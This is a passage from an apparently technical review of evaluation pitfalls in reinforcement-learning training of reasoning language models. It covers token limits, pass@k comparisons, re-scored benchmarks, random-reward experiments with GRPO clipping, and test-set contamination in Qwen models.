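In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured this effect in 20 released models, comparing each with the model it was trained from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from finishing more or fewer answers. Yang then selected the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models solved 68% of these and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000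 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, extra length raised the starting models from 38% to 59%, below the trained models' 65%.

A real improvement remained when the starting model had enough room to finish its answers. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under a limit that their starting model rarely hit. All sixteen became more accurate on the physics problems they finished, which added about three points to their scores on average. Yang recommends comparing the two models at or above the limit used in training.

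A tight token limit can also hide a gain. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B learned to write longer answers than its starting model, and at a limit of 2,000 tokens the share of answers it finished fell from 98% to 65%.

### One sample or many

Comparing the starting model's pass@1 with the trained model's pass@k counts the benefit of extra attempts as a gain from training. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small trained model averages 46.2% over eight attempts per question on AIME 2024, and its pass@8 is 70.0%. Using the first figure as the "before" score and the second as the "after" score would show a gain of 23.8 points, even though both scores come from the same model.

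The similar notation makes it easy to overlook that avg@32 and maj@32 measure different things. Avg@32 is the average accuracy of 32 single attempts, so it estimates pass@1 with less noise than one attempt would. Maj@32 scores only the most common of 32 answers.

Reporting results at only one value of k can mislead, even when both models are scored at the same k. Hochlehnert and colleagues give the difference between several trained models and their starting models at three values of k. AMC here is a 40-question set from the American Mathematics Competitions.

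| Trained model and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning), AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC 2023 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought (reinforcement learning), AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| s1.1-7B (supervised), AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

DeepScaleR's nine-point lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 disappears when both get ten attempts, while the lead of s1.1-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, more than doubles. Plotting accuracy against k for the starting and trained models shows this difference, which no single column of the table does. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that pass@k falls only where pass@1 also falls. The second and third rows contradict this, but each fall is about one question, which is too small to establish the opposite claim.

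### A standardised re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since sampling alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points on a 30-question test like AIME 2024, and none of the AIME 2024 standard deviations in their main comparison exceeds 8.9. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

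They then re-evaluated published models on six mathematics benchmarks with one software package and one type of processor. They averaged scores over ten seeds for AIME and AMC and over three for the larger benchmarks. The length limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models that couldn't handle more.

Gains from reinforcement learning shrank most when the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three Open-RS models trained from it scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Among the models trained from this starting model, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, reaching 37.0% on AIME 2024.

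Gains over purely pre-trained models held up better. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the method, but the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Only Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B beat the instruction-tuned version of its starting model, scoring 83.9% compared with 77.1%.

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gave large gains that also appeared on a newer test. OpenThinker rose from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. This doesn't show that supervised training is better in general, because these models learned from worked solutions, which reinforcement learning doesn't supply. The supervised group also includes Eurus-2 PRIME, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning.

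The paper's main figure treats gains as insignificant when they fall within the spread of the starting model's individual runs. That is too strict for an average of ten runs, whose standard error is about a third of the spread. On AIME 2024, STILL-3, another model trained from R1-Distill, beats R1-Distill by 6.0 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. But Tu and colleagues found a lead of 0.3 points using 32 answers per question. The standard error across seeds evidently understates how much results differ between evaluation setups.

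Repeating an evaluation with different seeds also doesn't measure variation between training runs, since each released model comes from a single run. When the developers of the self-distillation method mentioned above repeated the training with three seeds, average accuracy on AIME 2024 ranged from 46.2% to 51.2%. Larger test sets help reduce noise from both evaluation and training. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained search-assisted models with five seeds and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with over 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125 questions.

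### Reported and re-scored results

Chandak and colleagues based their critique of starting scores on published figures, whereas Tu and colleagues ran the models themselves. They re-measured 14 scores reported by model developers, using one answer checker and matched sampling budgets and averaging 32 single attempts per question. Eight of the reported scores were higher than the re-measured ones and six were lower, so the errors don't all make the trained model look better.

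That comparison covers only trained models, so it can't show by itself how much a gain shrank. A second set of results in the same paper includes the starting models. The table combines both sets of results for AIME 2024.

| Trained model | Reported (%) | Re-scored (%) | Starting model re-scored (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | 31.15 | −0.21 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | 31.15 | +0.31 |
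| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | 31.15 | +7.39 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.13 | 45.62 | 31.15 | +14.47 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 | 15.62 | +35.94 |

The first two gains vanish, while the last two remain large. The results for Nemotron, which its developers trained for unusually long, also suggest that reinforcement learning can improve some models that have already learned from a stronger one. DAPO's starting model is purely pre-trained, so its score is the most likely to be too low. Lyu found almost no gain from answer format in the 32-billion-parameter pair with the same starting model, although on different benchmarks.

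Tu and colleagues present the gap between reported and re-scored results as evidence of how sensitive scores are to evaluation choices, and warn against reading it as a measure of exaggeration. Some developers reported pass@1 and others an average over many samples, with different temperatures and prompts, so the gap reflects differences in metric and budget as well as in the models' behaviour.

Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Tu and colleagues say that different selections of AIME questions and different answer formats for AMC can shift accuracy by several points, and that model descriptions often don't identify the exact version. The comparison can favour the trained model if a paper copies its "before" score from an earlier publication and measures "after" on an easier version, or on one whose answer format the model has practised. Running both models on the same file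 removes the problem.

### Questions left unanswered

A model can also raise its score by attempting more questions. Benchmarks usually give zero for both missing and wrong answers, so guessing can't lower the score. Tu and colleagues therefore counted unanswered questions on a factual test and compared accuracy on the questions all the models attempted, which they call shared accuracy.

| Model | Not attempted | Shared accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
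|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| Supervised reasoning version | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both reasoning versions answered about a thousand more questions than the original. They were no more accurate on the questions the original also answered, and they were more overconfident. Since the supervised version shows the same pattern, reinforcement learning isn't the specific cause.

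This matters when a paper claims that training made a model more honest or reliable. Suppose a model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 60 right. After training it attempts all 1,000 and gets 90 right, 50 of them among the original 500. Its overall accuracy has risen from 6% to 9%, but its wrong answers have risen from 440 to 910, and its correct answers on the original 500 have fallen from 60 to 50. A user who relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer is worse off. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that learns to skip hard questions will look more accurate on the ones it attempts. A paper claiming a gain in honesty should therefore report the numbers of correct, wrong and unanswered questions separately for both models, along with each model's accuracy on the questions both attempted.

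Shared accuracy leaves out the questions that only one model attempted, which are the ones affected by a change in willingness to answer. Tu and colleagues also count a question as not attempted whenever their software finds no answer, so the 1,136 may include answers in an unexpected format as well as refusals. Someone would have to read a sample of those responses to tell how much of the change was in honesty and how much was in formatting.

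A model can also attempt more questions and give better answers. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-V3 left 480. R1 also had higher shared accuracy (34.6% compared with 27.5%) and lower calibration error. But the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

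## Random rewards and the training algorithm

Matched settings remove errors in the evaluation, but the trained model still differs from the starting model by many parameter updates. A random-reward run shows whether those updates change the score by themselves.

In theory, training with random rewards should leave a model's score unchanged when averaged over several runs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give the argument in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*. Reinforcement learning tries to follow the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises a model's expected reward fastest. If a fair coin sets the rewards, a model that gets 20% of its answers right and a model that gets 90% right both receive half a point per answer on average. No change to the model can raise that average, so the gradient is zero.

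### The experiment that made the control famous

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and GRPO used those 1,024 answers to make eight parameter updates. A run lasted 300 steps and took about a day on eight A100 processors. The researchers left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model to avoid complicating the comparison. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a figure that later critics dispute.

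| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | it matches the known correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority-vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 samples | +27.1 |
| One example | it matches the correct answer to the only question used in training | +26.0 |
| Wrong-label | it matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | a fair coin lands heads | +21.4 |
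| Format | it contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, leads with the results for random and true rewards. The other four figures come from the first version, from June 2025. The majority-vote labels in this experiment stay fixed throughout training, whereas in Gao's version the vote changes with the model.

More informative rewards did not always produce larger gains. A format reward encourages something the checker needs, yet it helped less than the random reward. Random rewards did work more slowly than the others, though. After 150 steps, the run with random rewards had reached 65.0% and the run with true rewards 78.2%.

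The wrong labels that produced a gain in the table still carry useful information. To get them, Shao and colleagues took the starting model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. They suggest that many of these labels are close to the right answer, and that the reward therefore reinforces mostly sound reasoning. A model also has to finish its solution and give a readable answer to match any label. Because of the selection, this run trained on a different set of questions from the others, so its gain isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

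Random rewards can't benefit from any of this. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The fact that most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct therefore doesn't explain the gains.

The model also eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the researchers changed the reward probability from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about one question in 64 has a rewarded answer in a given step. That answer gets an advantage of +3.87, and the question's 15 other answers get −0.26 each. At a probability of zero, all the advantages are zero and the score didn't change, which suggests that the training code had no other source of learning.

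Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from true rewards but almost nothing from the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%, gained at most 7.4 points from any reward, and lost 11.5 points with the worst one.

### Code without a computer

Shao and colleagues looked for something that the Qwen model does and the others don't. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, which it could not run. The researchers call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, gave 10.816653826391969 as the output without running it, and then gave the correct exact answer, 3√13.

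The model's answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they used Python and 35.0% of the time when they didn't, according to the paper's results table (the introduction gives 28.0% for the second figure). Most of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, that share rose more gradually and peaked at 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model had switched from plain language to Python.

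A correlation like this could arise because the model happens to use Python on easier questions. So the researchers forced every answer to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

Code reasoning explains only part of the gain. The researchers also trained the model with no reward for any answer containing Python. Format rewards then stopped helping, but wrong-label rewards raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. The researchers suggest that training can also bring out other helpful behaviors, such as less repetition.

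### The clipping account

If the random reward doesn't favour Python, something else in the training must. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule. The idea comes from the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, who observe that clipping lets training easily raise the probability of a likely token but limits how much it can raise that of an unlikely one. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes the passage.

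The ratio that clipping limits, between a token's current and original probabilities, is 1 at the first of the eight updates and drifts during the rest. With the usual clip range of 0.2, the algorithm stops raising a token once the ratio passes 1.2 and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Pushes back towards the old probability still count. When a coin sets the rewards, upward and downward pushes balance on average inside these limits but not outside them:

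| Current probability | If the coin favours the answer | If it doesn't | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 times the old one | Up | None | Up |
| Between the limits | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 times the old one | None | Down | Down |

So clipping pulls a token's probability back when it moves too far in either direction. For likely tokens, it corrects only falls. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024. Once it has risen by 0.004, clipping blocks further increases, and the random reward can only push it down. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability exceeds 1, so this token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping never pulls it back down after a rise. The same is true of every token whose probability is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

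According to this account, many updates make the model do more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that includes writing Python, which works well. OLMo2-7B never writes Python, so training has none to amplify. A fine-tuned version, OLMo2-7B-SFT, uses Python in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those are right, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language. The algorithm has the same bias in all three models, and its effect on the score depends on how well the amplified behaviour works.

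Shao and colleagues tested the account by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted the rule from the code, enlarged the batch for each update to cover all 1,024 answers, or had the model write only enough answers for one update. In the second and third cases the ratio is always exactly 1, so clipping can't happen. With clipping on, the average probability of the model's tokens and the use of Python rose together during training. With clipping off, the average probability stayed roughly constant, and none of the three variants produced a reliable gain in 650 steps.

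The two variants with a single update per step also made only an eighth as many updates, which could partly explain why they stayed flat. It probably isn't the full reason, since they still made 650 updates, as many as the standard run makes in 81 steps, and the researchers report clear gains for every reward within 50 steps. The variant with the rule deleted kept all eight updates per step, and its results were erratic, with some seeds reaching high scores and others declining. The first version of the paper therefore treats clipping as a hypothesis and leaves the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the latest version makes the stronger claim that the bias explains the result.

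### Simpler algorithms

Oertell and colleagues used random rewards to compare four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with problems from MATH. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, are designed to follow the true policy gradient or a close variant of it. The other two, GRPO and the older PPO, which introduced clipping, add practical shortcuts that can make their updates deviate from that gradient.

RLOO is the easiest algorithm to compare with GRPO. It scores each answer by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward of the other answers in the group. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, that average is 1/3 for each rewarded answer, which scores +2/3, and 2/3 for each unrewarded answer, which scores −2/3. RLOO doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation.

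RLoo and REBEL raised the score with true rewards and, as the theory predicts, left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably with random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to the shortcuts, such as clipping and reward normalisation. Normalisation is the less likely cause, because dividing by the standard deviation still leaves the average advantage at zero when the rewards are independent of the answers.

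They also reproduced the bias without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, which is a choice between two options with uncertain rewards. Both options had the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not favour either option, but GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely to be chosen at the start. This supports the direction of the bias that Shao and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to add 21 points to a benchmark score.

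The argument that a zero average gradient means a flat score also has a gap, because equal and opposite updates can have unequal effects on the score. Suppose a model uses a good method on 10% of questions, which is odds of 1 to 9. Tripling the odds raises the figure to 25%, and dividing them by three lowers it to about 4%, so the average of the two outcomes is above 14%. Starting from 90%, the same two updates give an average below 86%. An unbiased algorithm could therefore still change the average score, though less predictably than a biased one.

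### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Shao and colleagues' learning rate, batch size, group size and training questions, several times with clipping and several times without. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average, or roughly four tokens in an answer of 4,096, and at most 0.2% at any point in training.

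They back this up by calculating, for each answer, the size of the ordinary training signal and of the correction from clipping at the upper limit. With the experiment's settings, the ordinary signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

A ratio of 17 to 1 doesn't rule out an effect from the clipping bias, because under random rewards the ordinary signal points in a different direction each time and largely cancels, whereas a bias accumulates. A run of 300 steps makes 2,400 updates. If each one adds a random push of size 17, the typical total is 17 × √2,400, or about 830. A push of size 1 that always points the same way adds up to 2,400. The real correction is probably smaller than the bound allows and less consistent than this example assumes. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence than this calculation.

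Chen and colleagues found that clipping reduces entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible continuations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Shao and colleagues likewise found that clipping concentrates the model on its existing preferences, but the two groups disagree about whether this concentration improves the score. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy rose and when it fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME exams, its score fluctuated without improving much.

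They also prove that entropy changes on average even without clipping, although the random updates cancel out on average. The change in each step is small because it is proportional to the square of the step size, and its direction depends on the model. With two options, entropy falls if the more likely one has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above that.

Their results extend beyond the Qwen family to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Under random rewards without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its updates grew out of control and the score collapsed, a kind of failure that clipping is meant to prevent. The model also improved with clipping and a limit of 8,192 tokens, but part of that improvement could come from shorter answers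 that fit within the limit more often, as Yang found in similar models.

### The reward-misalignment model

In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. Take a group of 16 answers of which 12 are correct. With true rewards the group's average is 0.75, so each correct answer scores 0.25 above it, and the 12 together get a total push of +3. With a coin, some wrong answers earn a reward and some correct ones miss out, and the total push on the correct answers averages zero. The loss of 3 is what they call damage. For a group of G answers with c correct, the average damage is

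damage = c(G − c) / G

| Correct answers out of 16 | Average damage | Typical variation under a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Above the halfway point, both figures fall as the model gets stronger. Chen and colleagues also prove that in this range, groups with more rewarded wrong answers than unrewarded correct ones account for less of the damage. They conclude that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards.

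The model explains well why training curves are smoother for strong models, since the push on correct answers varies less from group to group, but it doesn't explain why the score should rise. Damage measures how much worse coin-flip rewards are than true rewards, but explaining a rise requires comparing the trained model with the starting model. With coin-flip rewards, the average push on correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models. A strong model suffers little damage mainly because true rewards would have added little. The damage formula is also symmetrical, so a group with 4 correct answers suffers the same damage as a group with 12.

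Mao and colleagues tested the idea by removing the differences it relies on. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards, so the same wrong answers were rewarded in both cases. The later checkpoint still gained more, averaging 13.7 points against 2.9 for the earlier one with one set of answers, and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. Something about the model being trained must matter besides the quality of the answers it trains on.

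The second comparison is weaker than it appears from its averages, each of which covers 16 runs. The best run in the 4.5-point average went from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average. The 13.7-point average depends much less on its best run and would still be close to 12 without it.

### Where the experiments differ

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The table covers the runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training settings for Oertell and colleagues come from Chen and colleagues' description.

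| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Random rewards with clipping | Large gains | Up or down, depending on the seed | Sometimes down |
| Random rewards without clipping | No reliable gain, erratic if the rule is deleted | Flat with RLoo and REBEL | Often up |

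Oertell and colleagues also limited answers in training to 1,024 tokens, although the model can handle 4,096. With their lower learning rate, each update moves the model less, so a steady bias would need five times as many updates to have the same effect, and a random drift 25 times as many. But the learning rate is unlikely to explain why scores stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, because GRPO changed the score a great deal in the same study.

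The prompts are a further complication. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, and they say that Shao and colleagues did not. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* reports using the official Qwen prompt and says that this prompt asks for a box. A difference in prompts could have a large effect on scores. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with an irrelevant prompt than with the default one. A run that starts from a poor prompt has more room to improve, whatever the reward.

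The measurements agree better than the conclusions do, because "without clipping" covers two different experiments. In one, the algorithm updates the model once on each batch of answers before the model writes new ones, so there is nothing to clip. Shao and colleagues found flat scores in that case, and the flat scores under RLOO fit the same pattern. In the other, the algorithm makes several updates on the same batch with the clipping rule removed, so the model can change a lot. Shao and colleagues found erratic results there, including some high scores, and Chen and colleagues often saw improvement in runs of this kind.

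Both groups therefore found that a model can gain from random rewards without clipping. Neither established whether it gains on average or whether clipping makes gains more likely. Chen and colleagues average six runs in their comparison of models, which is few for results this variable. In the set of 16 runs with one extreme success, the standard error of the average gain is at least 4 points, so even with 16 runs, a gain of 4.5 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A better test would run dozens of seeds with and without clipping, keep the number of updates the same, and report the average change with its uncertainty.

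Neither group has shown why scores in such runs tend to rise in some models when they could as easily fall. The main remaining possible explanations are leaked test questions and differences in what the starting model can already do.

### What an auditor can infer

An auditor can use a random-reward run without knowing which mechanism is responsible for its effect. The run measures the effect of updating the model without information about correctness. This effect may be positive, negative or close to zero.

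The effect of random rewards depends on the whole training setup. If a paper trained with GRPO, eight updates per batch and a clip range of 0.2, the random-reward run needs the same settings. Finding no gain with RLOO would be weak evidence about that paper's result, as would finding no gain on OLMo2-7B if the paper reported its gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

One run of the control isn't enough, because the same settings can raise the score with one seed and lower it with another. The average over seeds estimates the control's effect, and the spread shows how large a gain could appear by luck in a paper that reports only one run.

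A gain under random rewards can be real. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered more MATH-500 questions correctly after training on coin-flip rewards. But the control undermines the claim that the gain came from what the reward measured. Shao and colleagues now recommend spurious rewards as diagnostic controls, along with tests on several model families.

In the experiment, the true reward added 29.1 points and the random reward added 21.4. The difference of 7.7 points, about a quarter of the true reward's gain, may understate what the model learned from correct answers, because the two runs changed the model in different ways. The model's use of Python rose and stayed high under random rewards, but under true rewards it rose at first and then declined as the model became better at solving problems in plain language. The true reward may therefore have produced some of the 21.4 points by improving the model's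 reasoning in words, while the random reward produced them by encouraging Python.

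## Random rewards, leaked test questions and what the starting model can already do

Rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points but barely changed OLMo2-7B's. The rewards carried no information in either case, so the difference must come from the models, the test questions or both. Perhaps Qwen had already seen the questions, and training helped it recall the answers. Or perhaps it was already good at mathematics but used that ability unreliably. Testing it on questions it can't have seen would distinguish between these explanations.

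### Finishing a question from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for leaked questions by cutting off the end of each one and letting the model continue the text. One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

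The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models came out in 2024, so the last two benchmarks show how often a model can complete a question that wasn't in its training data. Given 60% of the text, the models completed none of these questions. Given 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 questions from AIME 2025 and Llama completed three, presumably because the endings were easy to guess. The longer openings can therefore make unseen questions look leaked. Minerva Math has been public since 2022, yet the Qwen models could complete almost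 none of it, so age alone doesn't establish that a benchmark has leaked.

Because a model could have seen a question without its answer, Wu, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen did so 2.0% of the time and Llama 1.0%.

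The 53.6% is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues recorded for the same untrained model on the complete questions. This is possible because Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran the partial questions without a chat template, which suits the Qwen model better. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restores what the model could already do without the template.

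The leak also complicates the idea that random rewards help Qwen by making it write more Python. Some of the answers the model produced from partial questions contained Python code that it never ran. Its training data may have included solutions in that style, in which case the model could be recalling a solution when it switches to Python.

Research on the model's internals supports the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues report that Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, altered activity in particular layers and neurons and argued that the middle layers retrieve memorised answers while later layers adapt to what was retrieved. Yan, Li and colleagues also saw smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attributed to better formatting or to ability the model wasn't using. If they are right, recall isn't the only source of gains, even in a model clearly exposed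 to leaked test questions.

The partial-question test shows that Qwen2.5's training data included much of MATH-500, but not that random rewards raised the score on those questions in particular. A more direct test would compare the gain on questions whose missing text the model can fill in with the gain on the rest, although the questions it can fill in may also be easier to solve.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

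Wu, Zhang and colleagues next trained models on problems that could not have leaked. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the integers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those integers. They trained on 5-step and 10-step expressions, with 700 training and 300 validation problems for each length.

The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, which a model rarely gets exactly right. An all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero. The researchers gave partial credit instead, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

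reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

For that example, an answer of 8586.5 earns about 0.75. An answer of 8600 earns about 0.50, because its absolute error is more than 1 but its relative error is tiny.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 samples from the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small improvement on 5-step problems mostly disappeared on 10-step ones. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly, except that even with correct rewards it didn't beat the best of 16 samples from its starting model.

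Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that if mathematical ability were behind the gains from random rewards, those gains should have appeared on the new problems too. They conclude that leaked questions are the main cause. The result is good evidence that random rewards don't help Qwen on every kind of mathematics, but it doesn't establish that leakage is the main cause. Unlike MATH-500, the new problems require long exact calculation instead of insight into a competition problem, and the researchers measured partial credit instead of accuracy. Qwen also gets worse at these expressions as the number of steps grows. The gain would be small whether Qwen lacked leaked answers or lacked the ability to solve the problems, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

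The researchers also compared the wording of answers before and after training. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on 5-step arithmetic, where 1 means identical text. They take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. But the two figures come from separate training runs on different kinds of problem, which could produce the gap without any memorisation.

### Gains where there is no sign of a leak

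Separating the two explanations requires questions that are new to the model but within its ability. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions in KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark meant to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could exactly complete any question in its Operation category, even when given 80% of the question's text.

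They trained both models with DAPO, the GRPO variant, on competition problems for the mathematics tests and on synthetic puzzles for the logic tests. The table shows some of the scores in percent. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, and Logic is another KOR-Bench category.

| Model and test | Start | Random reward | Format reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 71.0 |
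| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama, Logic | 28.8 | 23.6 | 28.0 | 34.4 |

Random rewards added 26.4 points to Qwen's score on Operation, more than they added on MATH-500, whose questions had leaked. They also helped Llama on Operation, although they made it worse at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to model-task alignment, meaning how well the starting model can already do the task. They measure it by pass@k, which is how often at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They expect even a poor reward to elicit correct answers when pass@k is high, but only correct rewards to work when it is low.

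Earlier work had found that training on one well-chosen question could improve a model about as much as training on a full dataset. Wu, Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to this kind of training. They find that one example generally helps on the specific task it comes from, but that minimal training gives broad gains mainly in areas where the model is already strong.

Alignment fits most of the table, though formatting also explains some of it. On Operation, Llama gained 8.8 points from random rewards and 8.4 from a reward for format alone, so its gain need not involve reasoning. Qwen gained 16.4 points more there from random rewards than from format rewards, and formatting can't easily explain that difference.

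BBH is harder for the hypothesis to explain. Qwen started at 45.2% there, well above its 27.2% on Operation, yet random rewards lowered its score by 12.5 points. The researchers classify BBH as weakly aligned based on pass@k, not the score on one attempt. Sorting the tasks into strong and weak doesn't show how high pass@k has to be before random rewards help. Each condition also has only one score, with no spread over training seeds, and random-reward runs with the same settings can produce very different results.

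Noisy rewards also affect model families differently. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. The models' starting abilities could explain this difference, but so could Qwen having remembered the test.

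### One model at several ages

Comparing Qwen with Llama leaves many differences uncontrolled, including size, training data and architecture. Mao and colleagues avoided most of these by comparing saved versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B, from different points in its original training. They generated 1,000 grade-school word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. Each update used four answers to one problem.

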